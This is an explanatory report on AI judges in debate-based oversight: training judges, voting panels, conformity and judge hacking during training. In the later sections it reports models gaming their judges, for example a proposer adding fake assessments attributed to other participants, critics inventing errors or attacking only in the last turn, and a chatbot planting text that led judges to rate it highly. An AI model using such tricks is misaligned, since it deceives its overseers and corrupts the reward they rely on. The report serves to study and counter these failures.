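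The experiment with the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge gives a partial answer. Easy questions were those for which an early version of the debater chose the right answer. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy on both, so it helped even with questions the early debater got wrong. But all the questions were about stories the judge could not see, like those in its training data, so the experiment did not test whether the judge's skill transfers to a new subject.

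### Training the judge or the critic

A developer with some known answers could use them to train the critic instead of the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a side experiment with fixed solutions to math problems. One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. The other rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

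The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to new problems, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its first opinion. The learning curves are not directly comparable because the two rewards measure different tasks. Still, the critic could recognize many mistakes that it struggled to convince the judge of.

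This is a reason to use known answers to train the judge, particularly on debates where a correct objection should change its verdict. Making the successful classifier the judge would be simpler but less safe, because it has the same abilities as the proposer and possibly the same blind spots. A developer may want a weaker judge because it is easier to trust.

### Rewarding the judge for its reasoning

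Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to copy good judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of judgments, one good and one bad, to make the good one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict is right.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human labels. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary chatbot requests, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request slightly and answering the altered version. To discourage the judge from choosing an answer by its position, the researchers could reward it only when it picked the better answer in both orders.

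The table compares the 70-billion-parameter version with three others: the original model, a judge trained with DPO on the same pairs, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Original model | DPO | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult answer pairs (JudgeBench) | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 68.9% |
| Instructions with several requirements | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Answers with known correctness | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
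| Human preferences | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 68.0% |

The first two tests count a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. Training helped most on tests with a definite standard and hardly changed agreement with human preferences. DPO achieved most of the improvement on JudgeBench. J1's 3.4-point lead over DPO is about 12 of the 350 pairs, so it could be partly luck.

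The judge in *J1* learned during training to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its first assessment. The paper's 2026 version adds a 32-billion-parameter judge that beats DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on some tests. It can also score a single answer, which suits a debate with one proposer better than choosing between two answers. But the training pairs include no debates, and a judge can spot many of the worse chatbot answers by noticing that they address a slightly different request.

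A correct verdict does not show that the judge's reasoning was sound. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a counting problem whose answer is 48. An untrained judge correctly rejected the answer 54, then ended its explanation by calling 54 "actually correct". Training that rewarded only correct verdicts would have rewarded this response.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this problem in a judge of mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge earned more for predicting a score closer to theirs. It could still earn the full reward by giving a faulty proof the right score and inventing the fault. Experts therefore also rated samples of the judge's explanations, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the two rewards:

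reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × quality of the explanation.

A judge that gives the right score but an explanation rated 0 now gets no reward. The reward also includes a factor for using the required format. The average quality of explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the increase may come from the judge learning to write what that model rates highly, rather than better explanations. Better evidence comes from human experts, who found that a proof writer trained with the judge fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition.

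### Training for consistency

Reinforcement learning can also make a judge more consistent without training it on correct answers. Liao and colleagues used it on Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges that had given contradictory verdicts when shown 57 rules at once. They first recorded the model's verdict on each rule separately. Then, when it judged the whole list at once, they rewarded it for reporting a violation if it had found any rule broken, and for reporting none otherwise.

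On new examples, the share of contradictory verdicts fell from 71% to 38%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list of rules but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so most of the improvement came from making the overall verdicts agree with the individual ones.

The training made the judge match its own earlier verdicts, whether or not they were right. Small error rates add up over 57 rules, so the separate verdicts may imply violations in many harmless exchanges, and the reward would then favor a judge that reports these false violations. A developer should first check the separate verdicts against some cases where the right answer is known. Liao and colleagues could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one. They did not test how either choice would affect a model trained on the judge's verdicts.

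### Testing beyond the training data

A judge can do well on held-out debates and still fail when the debaters improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong solution written by the same model. They trained some judges on solutions from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the math problems, then tested them on solutions from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

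All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer solutions improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and the gains were largest when the method included DPO. Judges trained on the newer solutions still did fairly well on the older ones, but continuing to train an existing judge on new examples gave the best balance between older and newer solutions. All the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new solutions to questions they had trained on, even though the new questions were of the same kind.

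A developer should keep some questions, some subjects and the strongest debaters out of training, and report the judge's accuracy on each of the three separately. A single average could hide poor accuracy outside the subjects the judge was trained on.

It also helps to check whether an unrelated judge rewards the same debaters. In the experiment with the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge, debaters' win rates with that judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one judge. But two judges can share a weakness, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a verdict that matches the correct answer.

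None of these tests replaces training debaters against the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary AI judges kept getting higher scores from those judges while a stronger judge scored them lower.

### What the judge inherits and who checks it

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a trained judge can assess far more answers than people can, but its standards still come from the examples and criteria people gave it. For example, a judge trained on the human verdicts from the hidden-story debates could inherit those judges' habit of overlooking decisive evidence. Judges trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning often learn from explanations written by another AI model, and may pick up that model's errors. A developer who keeps only the explanations that reach the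 right verdict will also keep any that reached it through bad reasoning.

Using a second AI model to check the judge raises the question of who checks that model. Its task can be easier than the judge's, though, because confirming an error that someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) makes the task easier still by giving its checking model an expert's notes on the proof. The model compares the judge's assessment with those notes and is told not to grade the proof itself.

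Shao and colleagues went further and had the models label new proofs, replacing human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. The judge assessed each proof many times, and the checking model voted on every error the judge reported. A proof received a low score if enough of the reported errors were confirmed, and full marks if none were. Unclear cases were sent to human experts or dropped from the training data. In spot checks, the models' labels agreed well with those of experts.

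Having the judge assess a proof repeatedly helps if it sometimes detects the error. If each assessment has an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of 20 assessments will find it 88% of the time. But if the judge never detects that kind of error, the proof will get full marks, and the next version of the judge will learn to accept such proofs. Human experts therefore need to recheck some of the proofs that received full marks, as well as the unclear ones.

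## How to combine several judges

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time. A second judge can correct it only by getting that debate right, so the benefit of a panel depends on how much its members' errors overlap.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose three judges are each right 65% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

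0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 ≈ 0.72.

If three judges are each right 65% of the time and always err together, their majority vote is also right 65% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 35% of the time produce a correct majority only 28% of the time.

Most panels fall between these extremes, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose 70% of questions are ordinary and 30% are misleading, and each judge is right 80% of the time on the ordinary ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Each judge is still right 65% of the time overall.

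| Panel | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Three judges | 90% | 22% | 69% |
| Seven judges | 97% | 13% | 71% |
| Hundreds of judges | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The largest panel does slightly worse than the panel of seven because it is almost always wrong on misleading questions. Debaters can make such questions more common during training. If every question became misleading, a single judge would be right 30% of the time and the panel of seven only 13%.

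People share some of these weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, all four kinds of manipulation moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 7 to 11 percentage points, although no effect was significant on its own. The manipulated side wins about 59% of otherwise even debates with one judge, and 70% with nine equally susceptible judges who vote independently.

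### Panels of people

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three to test voting. The members of each group had read the same debate without seeing one another's verdicts. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it (*p* = 0.028 for both increases).

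These increases measure the debate's effect on a group's vote, not the benefit of voting itself. Of the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points in individual accuracy. When individual accuracy is near 50%, the accuracy of a majority vote by three independent judges changes by about 1.5 times as much as individual accuracy does. A 13-point individual gain would therefore produce a group gain of about 19.5 points, close to the 19.4 points the groups gained.

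The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals after the debate is a better measure of what voting adds. The 324 people from whom the groups came were right about 59% of the time, so weighted voting added about six points. With only 72 groups, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting's lead over a simple majority is even less certain, since weighted voting got 47 groups right and a simple majority got 45.

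Weighting votes by confidence is sensible in principle. If judges err independently, the ideal weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first should outvote five of the second. But people in these experiments who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right only 75% of the time, which gives a weight of 1.10, enough to outvote only two of the 60% judges. A developer should therefore base the weights on how often each judge has been right at a given level of confidence.

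In one experiment, discussion did not make human judges more accurate. The 127 participants read a debate, gave a verdict, and then talked in small groups in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. Six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 63% to 62%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A developer who accepts only confident verdicts would therefore accept more of them after a discussion, even though they were no more reliable.

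### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, most of which consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some judges on each panel a true general belief and the others a false one, and either group could outnumber the other by one. After the debate, a majority vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. A weighted vote was right 55.3% of the time with three judges and 62.1% with seven. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The seven-judge weighted vote had already been right 63.1% of the time before the debate.

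The experiment's design kept these averages close to 50%. Most members had the true belief in half of the three-judge panels and the false belief in the other half. The first group voted correctly 95% of the time and the second 12%. This shows that a vote preserves an error most of the panel shares, but it is much weaker evidence about models that nobody has given a false belief.

Requiring three copies of the model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022). Part of this decline may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, which could account for most of the net loss of 19 correct panels. Failing to agree is still a problem for a developer who needs a verdict on every debate, but it is a different problem from judges persuading one another of a wrong answer.

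Discussion without forced agreement significantly improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Their members' average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), while that of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Three-judge panels of different models also improved, but not significantly.

The gain in the diverse panels of seven is smaller when measured against their members' accuracy before the debate, which was 61.3%. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The judges in these panels had different demographic personas as well as different models, and they were less likely to adopt the false belief to begin with. The panels may have gained because some members still knew the right answer and could explain it. Nobody tested whether they would have done as well by voting.

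### Conformity

AI judges in the minority were more likely than those in the majority to change their answers. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges who disagreed with the other two changed their answer, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed. Both differences were highly significant.

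In panels where every judge was the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. If the better argument had decided these cases, they should have given up wrong answers more often.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
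| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, but their evidence for this is weak. In one analysis of the three-copy panels, minority judges with the true belief had about twice the odds of switching as those with the false belief, after accounting for confidence, but the corrected *p*-value was 0.22. Judges with the false belief may also have followed their instructions more firmly. The experiment gives good evidence that judges conform to a majority, and that diversity changed which minority judges switched in panels of seven (*p* < 0.001). The effect of diversity was not significant in panels of three.

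Discussion can spread other errors too. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four biases of AI judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position and for longer answers. Discussion sharply increased the biases, and they stayed higher in later rounds.

### Requiring every judge to accept

A panel can require a larger majority for one verdict than for the other. *When Consensus Acquits* describes a rule in the Mishnah, an ancient Jewish legal text, under which a court could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict. A developer who thinks accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one can require a larger majority to accept.

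AI judges often err by accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format they reviewed. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts 97% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. Requiring all three to accept lowers those figures to 73% and 3%.

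Zhou tried this rule with judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The proposer trained only on the Qwen judge's approval. In the most favorable of three training runs, the judges still unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers. The Llama judge alone accepted 57% in that run, so adding the other two hardly helped. The average unanimous acceptance rate across the three runs was 65%. A single larger Qwen model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the panel, with a TPR − FPR of 0.17 compared with 0.09.

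Before training, the judges individually accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time. They did so 44% of the time, so their errors overlapped even though the judges came from different companies. After training, the individual rates were 91%, 57% and 92%, which would produce unanimous acceptance 47% of the time even if the errors were independent. Most of the panel's failure after training therefore came from answers that had become more convincing to each judge.

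When Zhou trained the proposer with the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, while the proposer's accuracy did not change. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the proposer had learned something more general than the quirks of the three judges on the panel.

### Why no voting rule removes a shared error

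Zhou gives a proof for judges who respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let *s* be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and let *qᵢ*(*s*) be the probability that judge *i* accepts it. Assume that this probability never falls as *s* rises, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. Consider any voting rule that accepts an answer when all the judges do, and under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Majority voting, unanimity and fixed confidence weights all qualify. Then

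P(panel accepts) ≥ *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × … × *qₙ*(*s*),

because unanimous acceptance is always enough. If a wrong answer is so plausible that each of three judges accepts it 95% of the time, even the strictest rule accepts it 86% of the time, and a majority accepts it 99% of the time. As each judge's chance of accepting approaches 100%, so does the panel's.

A more practical way to avoid this result is to add a judge whose verdict depends on something other than plausibility, such as one that works out its own answer first or a program that runs tests. Rejecting unanimously accepted answers would also avoid it, but would throw out most of the correct ones. If the added judge accepts only 1% of wrong answers and every member must agree, the panel cannot accept more than 1% of them, but it also rejects every correct answer that the added judge rejects.

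### Juries against judge hacking

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. In a recursive debate, the two sides repeatedly narrow their dispute to a smaller claim, so a dishonest debater can steer toward a claim that the judge is likely to get wrong. If jurors have different weaknesses, most of them may correctly judge a claim that one gets wrong. Carro and colleagues designed their panels partly to test this proposal.

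Suppose each of three jurors is wrong on a fixed 3% of claims. If no two jurors are wrong on the same claim, the majority is never wrong. If their errors overlap only by chance, the majority is wrong on about 0.26% of claims, and if they overlap completely, on 3%. But a debater that chooses the claims needs only one of the remaining errors, and an error rate of 0.26% leaves 2,600 among a million claims it could choose from. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the corresponding condition for honesty to win is that the honest debater has an argument that survives even if the opponent chooses which small share of the judge's answers are wrong.

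The experiments provide stronger evidence that shared errors limit a panel than that diversity solves the problem. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that larger panels would not help when most members share a bias, and the results for panels of identical models matched that prediction. The improvement in diverse panels of seven is encouraging, but their debaters argued for assigned answers and had not trained to exploit the judges. Zhou's proposer had trained against a judge, and using judges from different model families did little to stop it.

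Zhou's proposer also had no opponent. A critic could have exposed errors that all three judges missed. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with rewarding a single model. No experiment has yet trained debaters with a diverse jury judging them.

### Choosing a panel

Three judges are a reasonable start, since none of the experiments shows a reliable benefit from more. The developer needs the third judge only when the first two disagree, because otherwise a third vote cannot change the majority. This gives the same verdicts as a full panel of three, and if the judges are independent and each right 65% of the time, it uses an average of 2.5 judges per debate.

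A developer can choose judges for a panel by testing candidates on the same debates with known answers and counting the errors they share. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer 4% of the time. If both do so 18% of the time, the second judge adds very little. A slightly less accurate judge that makes different errors may be more useful. Judges that use different methods are more likely to make different errors than judges made by different companies. For example, one judge might read the source while another runs the code.

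Agreement among the judges is a poor substitute for this test. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury whose verdicts the researchers set aside, partly because only 38.3% were unanimous and partly because they had no correct answers to check them against. But three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time are unanimous in only 32% of cases, so frequent disagreement can be a sign of independence. Zhou's judges, by contrast, were unanimous on most of the wrong answers.

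Judges should vote before they discuss the debate, and the developer should keep those votes. If the panel contains different models, it may be worth testing a discussion afterward and scoring the second set of verdicts separately. These experiments provide no evidence that the panel should be made to agree.

Mixing people with AI models could plausibly help, because people's errors vary more and models are often more accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found in *Wisdom from diversity* that mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than groups of only people or only models. Carro and colleagues' own mixed panels were less successful. Each of 105 people joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people that was not significant, and the models became less accurate during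 the discussion. The two models gave the same answer in only about a third of the discussions, so the person would usually have decided a majority vote.

Equal votes are a bad idea when one judge is much more accurate than the others. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was right 79% of the time after a debate, and people were right about 59% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of one such model and two people is right 73% of the time, worse than the model alone. With ideal weights, it would take four people who all disagreed with the model to overrule it. A developer with a strong AI judge and a few human ones will usually get more from the people by having them recheck a random sample of the AI's verdicts, including ones on which every AI judge agreed, than by giving them votes.

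## How to keep a judge reliable while debaters are trained to win

A panel can fail in the same way as a single judge once debaters train on its verdicts. The reward keeps rising while the accuracy of the answers stalls or falls. Zhou trained one copy of a model on a judge's approval and another on correct answers, and confirmed that the verdicts cause this divergence. When the model was trained on approval, its approval rose by 14 percentage points and its accuracy stayed flat. The copy trained on correct answers became 3 points more accurate, and the gap between its approval and accuracy hardly changed.

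### Why a good test score doesn't prevent judge hacking

Training makes some wrong answers far more common than they were in the judge's test. Which ones depends partly on the flaws in the judge that the model already happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a flaw's exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR,

where *N* is the number of answers in each training step, *p* is the share of them that trigger the flaw, and FPR is how often the judge accepts such an answer. Suppose a step has 256 answers. A flaw that 1% of answers trigger, and that works 60% of the time, earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A flaw that works 95% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of answers earns about 0.24. The model will probably learn to exploit the common flaw first, although the judge is more vulnerable to the rare one.

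Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on math problems with seven different judges. The model almost never triggered the judges' flaws by itself, so they first fine-tuned it to give a few worthless answers of 14 kinds. In the 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the first flaw to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. Without the fine-tuning, no flaw spread within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how long a model would take to discover one by itself.

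A judge's overall accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs and the judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the training method explains why. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers each problem several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, an accepted answer gets a weight of

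√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

That is 2.47 for the only accepted answer in the group and 0.54 for each answer when six are accepted. When the model can't solve a problem, a wrong answer that fools the judge is often the only one accepted, so it has a large effect.

### Debate training with a weaker judge

The fullest test of whether an opponent prevents judge hacking is a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in an American math competition. The judge, which they did not update during the experiment, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

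In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote a short critique first. A third version used the correct answers as the reward, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Fell |
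| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Leveled off |

Without an opponent, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (MCC) fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the upper limit, or about 45%. This is the less secure part of the result because it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and a single run on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

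The stability matters more in practice. If accuracy stays near its peak, a developer who can't tell where the peak is loses much less by stopping late.

In the baseline, the model learned to add fake assessments attributed to other participants to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained these 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A developer can notice this change without knowing the correct answers.

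Tricks like these can also work on new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Removing a few exploitable questions from the training data may therefore not help once debaters have learned the tricks.

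Debate training was also slower because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the judge mattered by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. They then compared having no opponent, a critic, and a critic followed by the proposer's rebuttal. The judge's verdicts and the model's accuracy held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no opponent.

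With the rebuttal, the weakened judge had nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critic. Its MCC was lower from the start but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. The rebuttal showed no advantage for the normal judge in an early trial.

Even with the extra round, critics facing the weakened judge often invented mistakes or misquoted the solution, and the rebuttals used accusations and emphatic formatting. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

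### Limiting the critic

All these results depended on a word limit. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. In early experiments without a limit, the judge favored length, so critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though accuracy remained stable.

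Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. Limiting the critic to 150 words has a drawback, because a subtle error may take longer to explain. They lessened this problem by leaving the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited, so the critic could search for an error at length before describing it briefly.

Telling the critic to be honest did not have the same effect. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Critics with more adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

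Whether the critic needs training at all is less clear. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, debates with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. But the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result when it imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those the judge preferred. On programming problems, this selection made solutions less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented the drop even when its critiques were not selected, and selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain.

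That experiment used only 28 questions, and because it selected from existing answers, the model couldn't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on another. A trained critic might be most useful, or do the most damage, where such tricks are involved. A developer should include an untrained critic as a comparison, since it at least can't learn the judge's weaknesses.

### Better answers from a worse judge

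Wells and colleagues had a less reassuring result with the judge, but training still improved the answers. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated the harder problems in a standard math benchmark, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between the accuracy reached by training without an opponent and the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

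Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. In debates with four turns, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal, sometimes agreeing at first and attacking only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

Answers can improve under such a judge because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose 90% of proposals are right, and the judge accepts 40% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

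0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455,

which is worse than a coin toss. But a right answer still earns eight times as much as a wrong one, so the proposer has a good reason to be right. If the critic improves until the judge accepts only 5% of either kind, that reason disappears.

Several differences could explain why the judge held up in one study and not in the other. Wells and colleagues let each turn run to 768 tokens (more than 500 words), while Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. Wells and colleagues also used a much weaker judge, and their four-turn debates gave the critic another turn after the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve and assess most of the benchmark, and they believe this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most proposals are right, a critic rewarded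 only for rejections has to win mainly by attacking right answers. The judge's strength and the length of critiques probably both contributed, because the weaker judge deteriorated faster within each study and Kenton and colleagues' debates failed without a word limit. The role of the problems is less certain, because neither study tried the other's problems. Wells and colleagues' results also come from a single random seed.

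### Does the judge's accuracy matter if the answers improve?

Kenton and colleagues would accept a dishonest critic in principle, because they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. One of their experiments supports this view. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

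This tolerance is safe only while right answers receive more reward than wrong ones. The judge's error rates show whether that gap is shrinking, possibly before the answers get worse. The critic's behavior may also matter in its own right, because one set of weights played both roles in this experiment, so rewarding invented objections changes the model that the developer will deploy. Kenton and colleagues left the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

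### The judge's ability or its distance from the debaters

Weaker judges did worse in both studies, but the cause could be their own ability or the gap in ability between them and the debaters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. If the gap matters, a judge becomes less safe as the debaters improve, even if its own ability doesn't change. If the judge's own ability matters more, choosing a better judge should help with any debater.

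Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, using eight judges in 12 pairings and no critic. The main measure was how much of its resistance to wrong answers a judge lost:

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has lost half its resistance. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started with an accuracy of 33%.

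| Judge | AUC before training | Resistance lost | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 9% |

Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones generally lost less resistance (correlation −0.69 across all 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The larger judge did better within each model family, but three judges of seven or eight billion parameters from different families lost between 37% and 85% of their resistance.

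Wang also compared two pairings and found that the smaller model began hacking its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model did. This happened even though the smaller model's judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, was further ahead of it than the larger model's judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, was ahead of the larger model. This suggests that the size of a judge's lead does not by itself determine how soon hacking begins, and a second comparison supported the same conclusion.

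These comparisons count against distance as the explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate its effect statistically from that of the judge's ability. The study also hardly tested the situation debate is meant for, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it could solve about as many problems as that model. This judge showed no sign of a distance effect, but it came from a different model family, so the comparison is hard to interpret. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, they both lowered its ability and increased its distance from the debaters, so their result fits either explanation.

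No model in Wang's study gained more than 4 points of accuracy from training on a judge's verdicts. Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' errors limited that model's gain. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points from correct answers, which was not statistically significant, so even a perfect judge might not have helped it much.

### Judges that reason before scoring

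Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether reasoning makes a judge a safer source of rewards. The researchers trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on ordinary chatbot requests. They then used those judges to train three chatbots for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

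When the judge gave a score immediately, the chatbots eventually earned almost perfect scores from it but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving the judge detailed criteria did not prevent it, nor did penalizing the chatbots for moving too far from their original behavior.

Chatbots trained with reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one chatbot had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to include text that led judges to rate its answers highly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same chatbot beat the reference model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn about this strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

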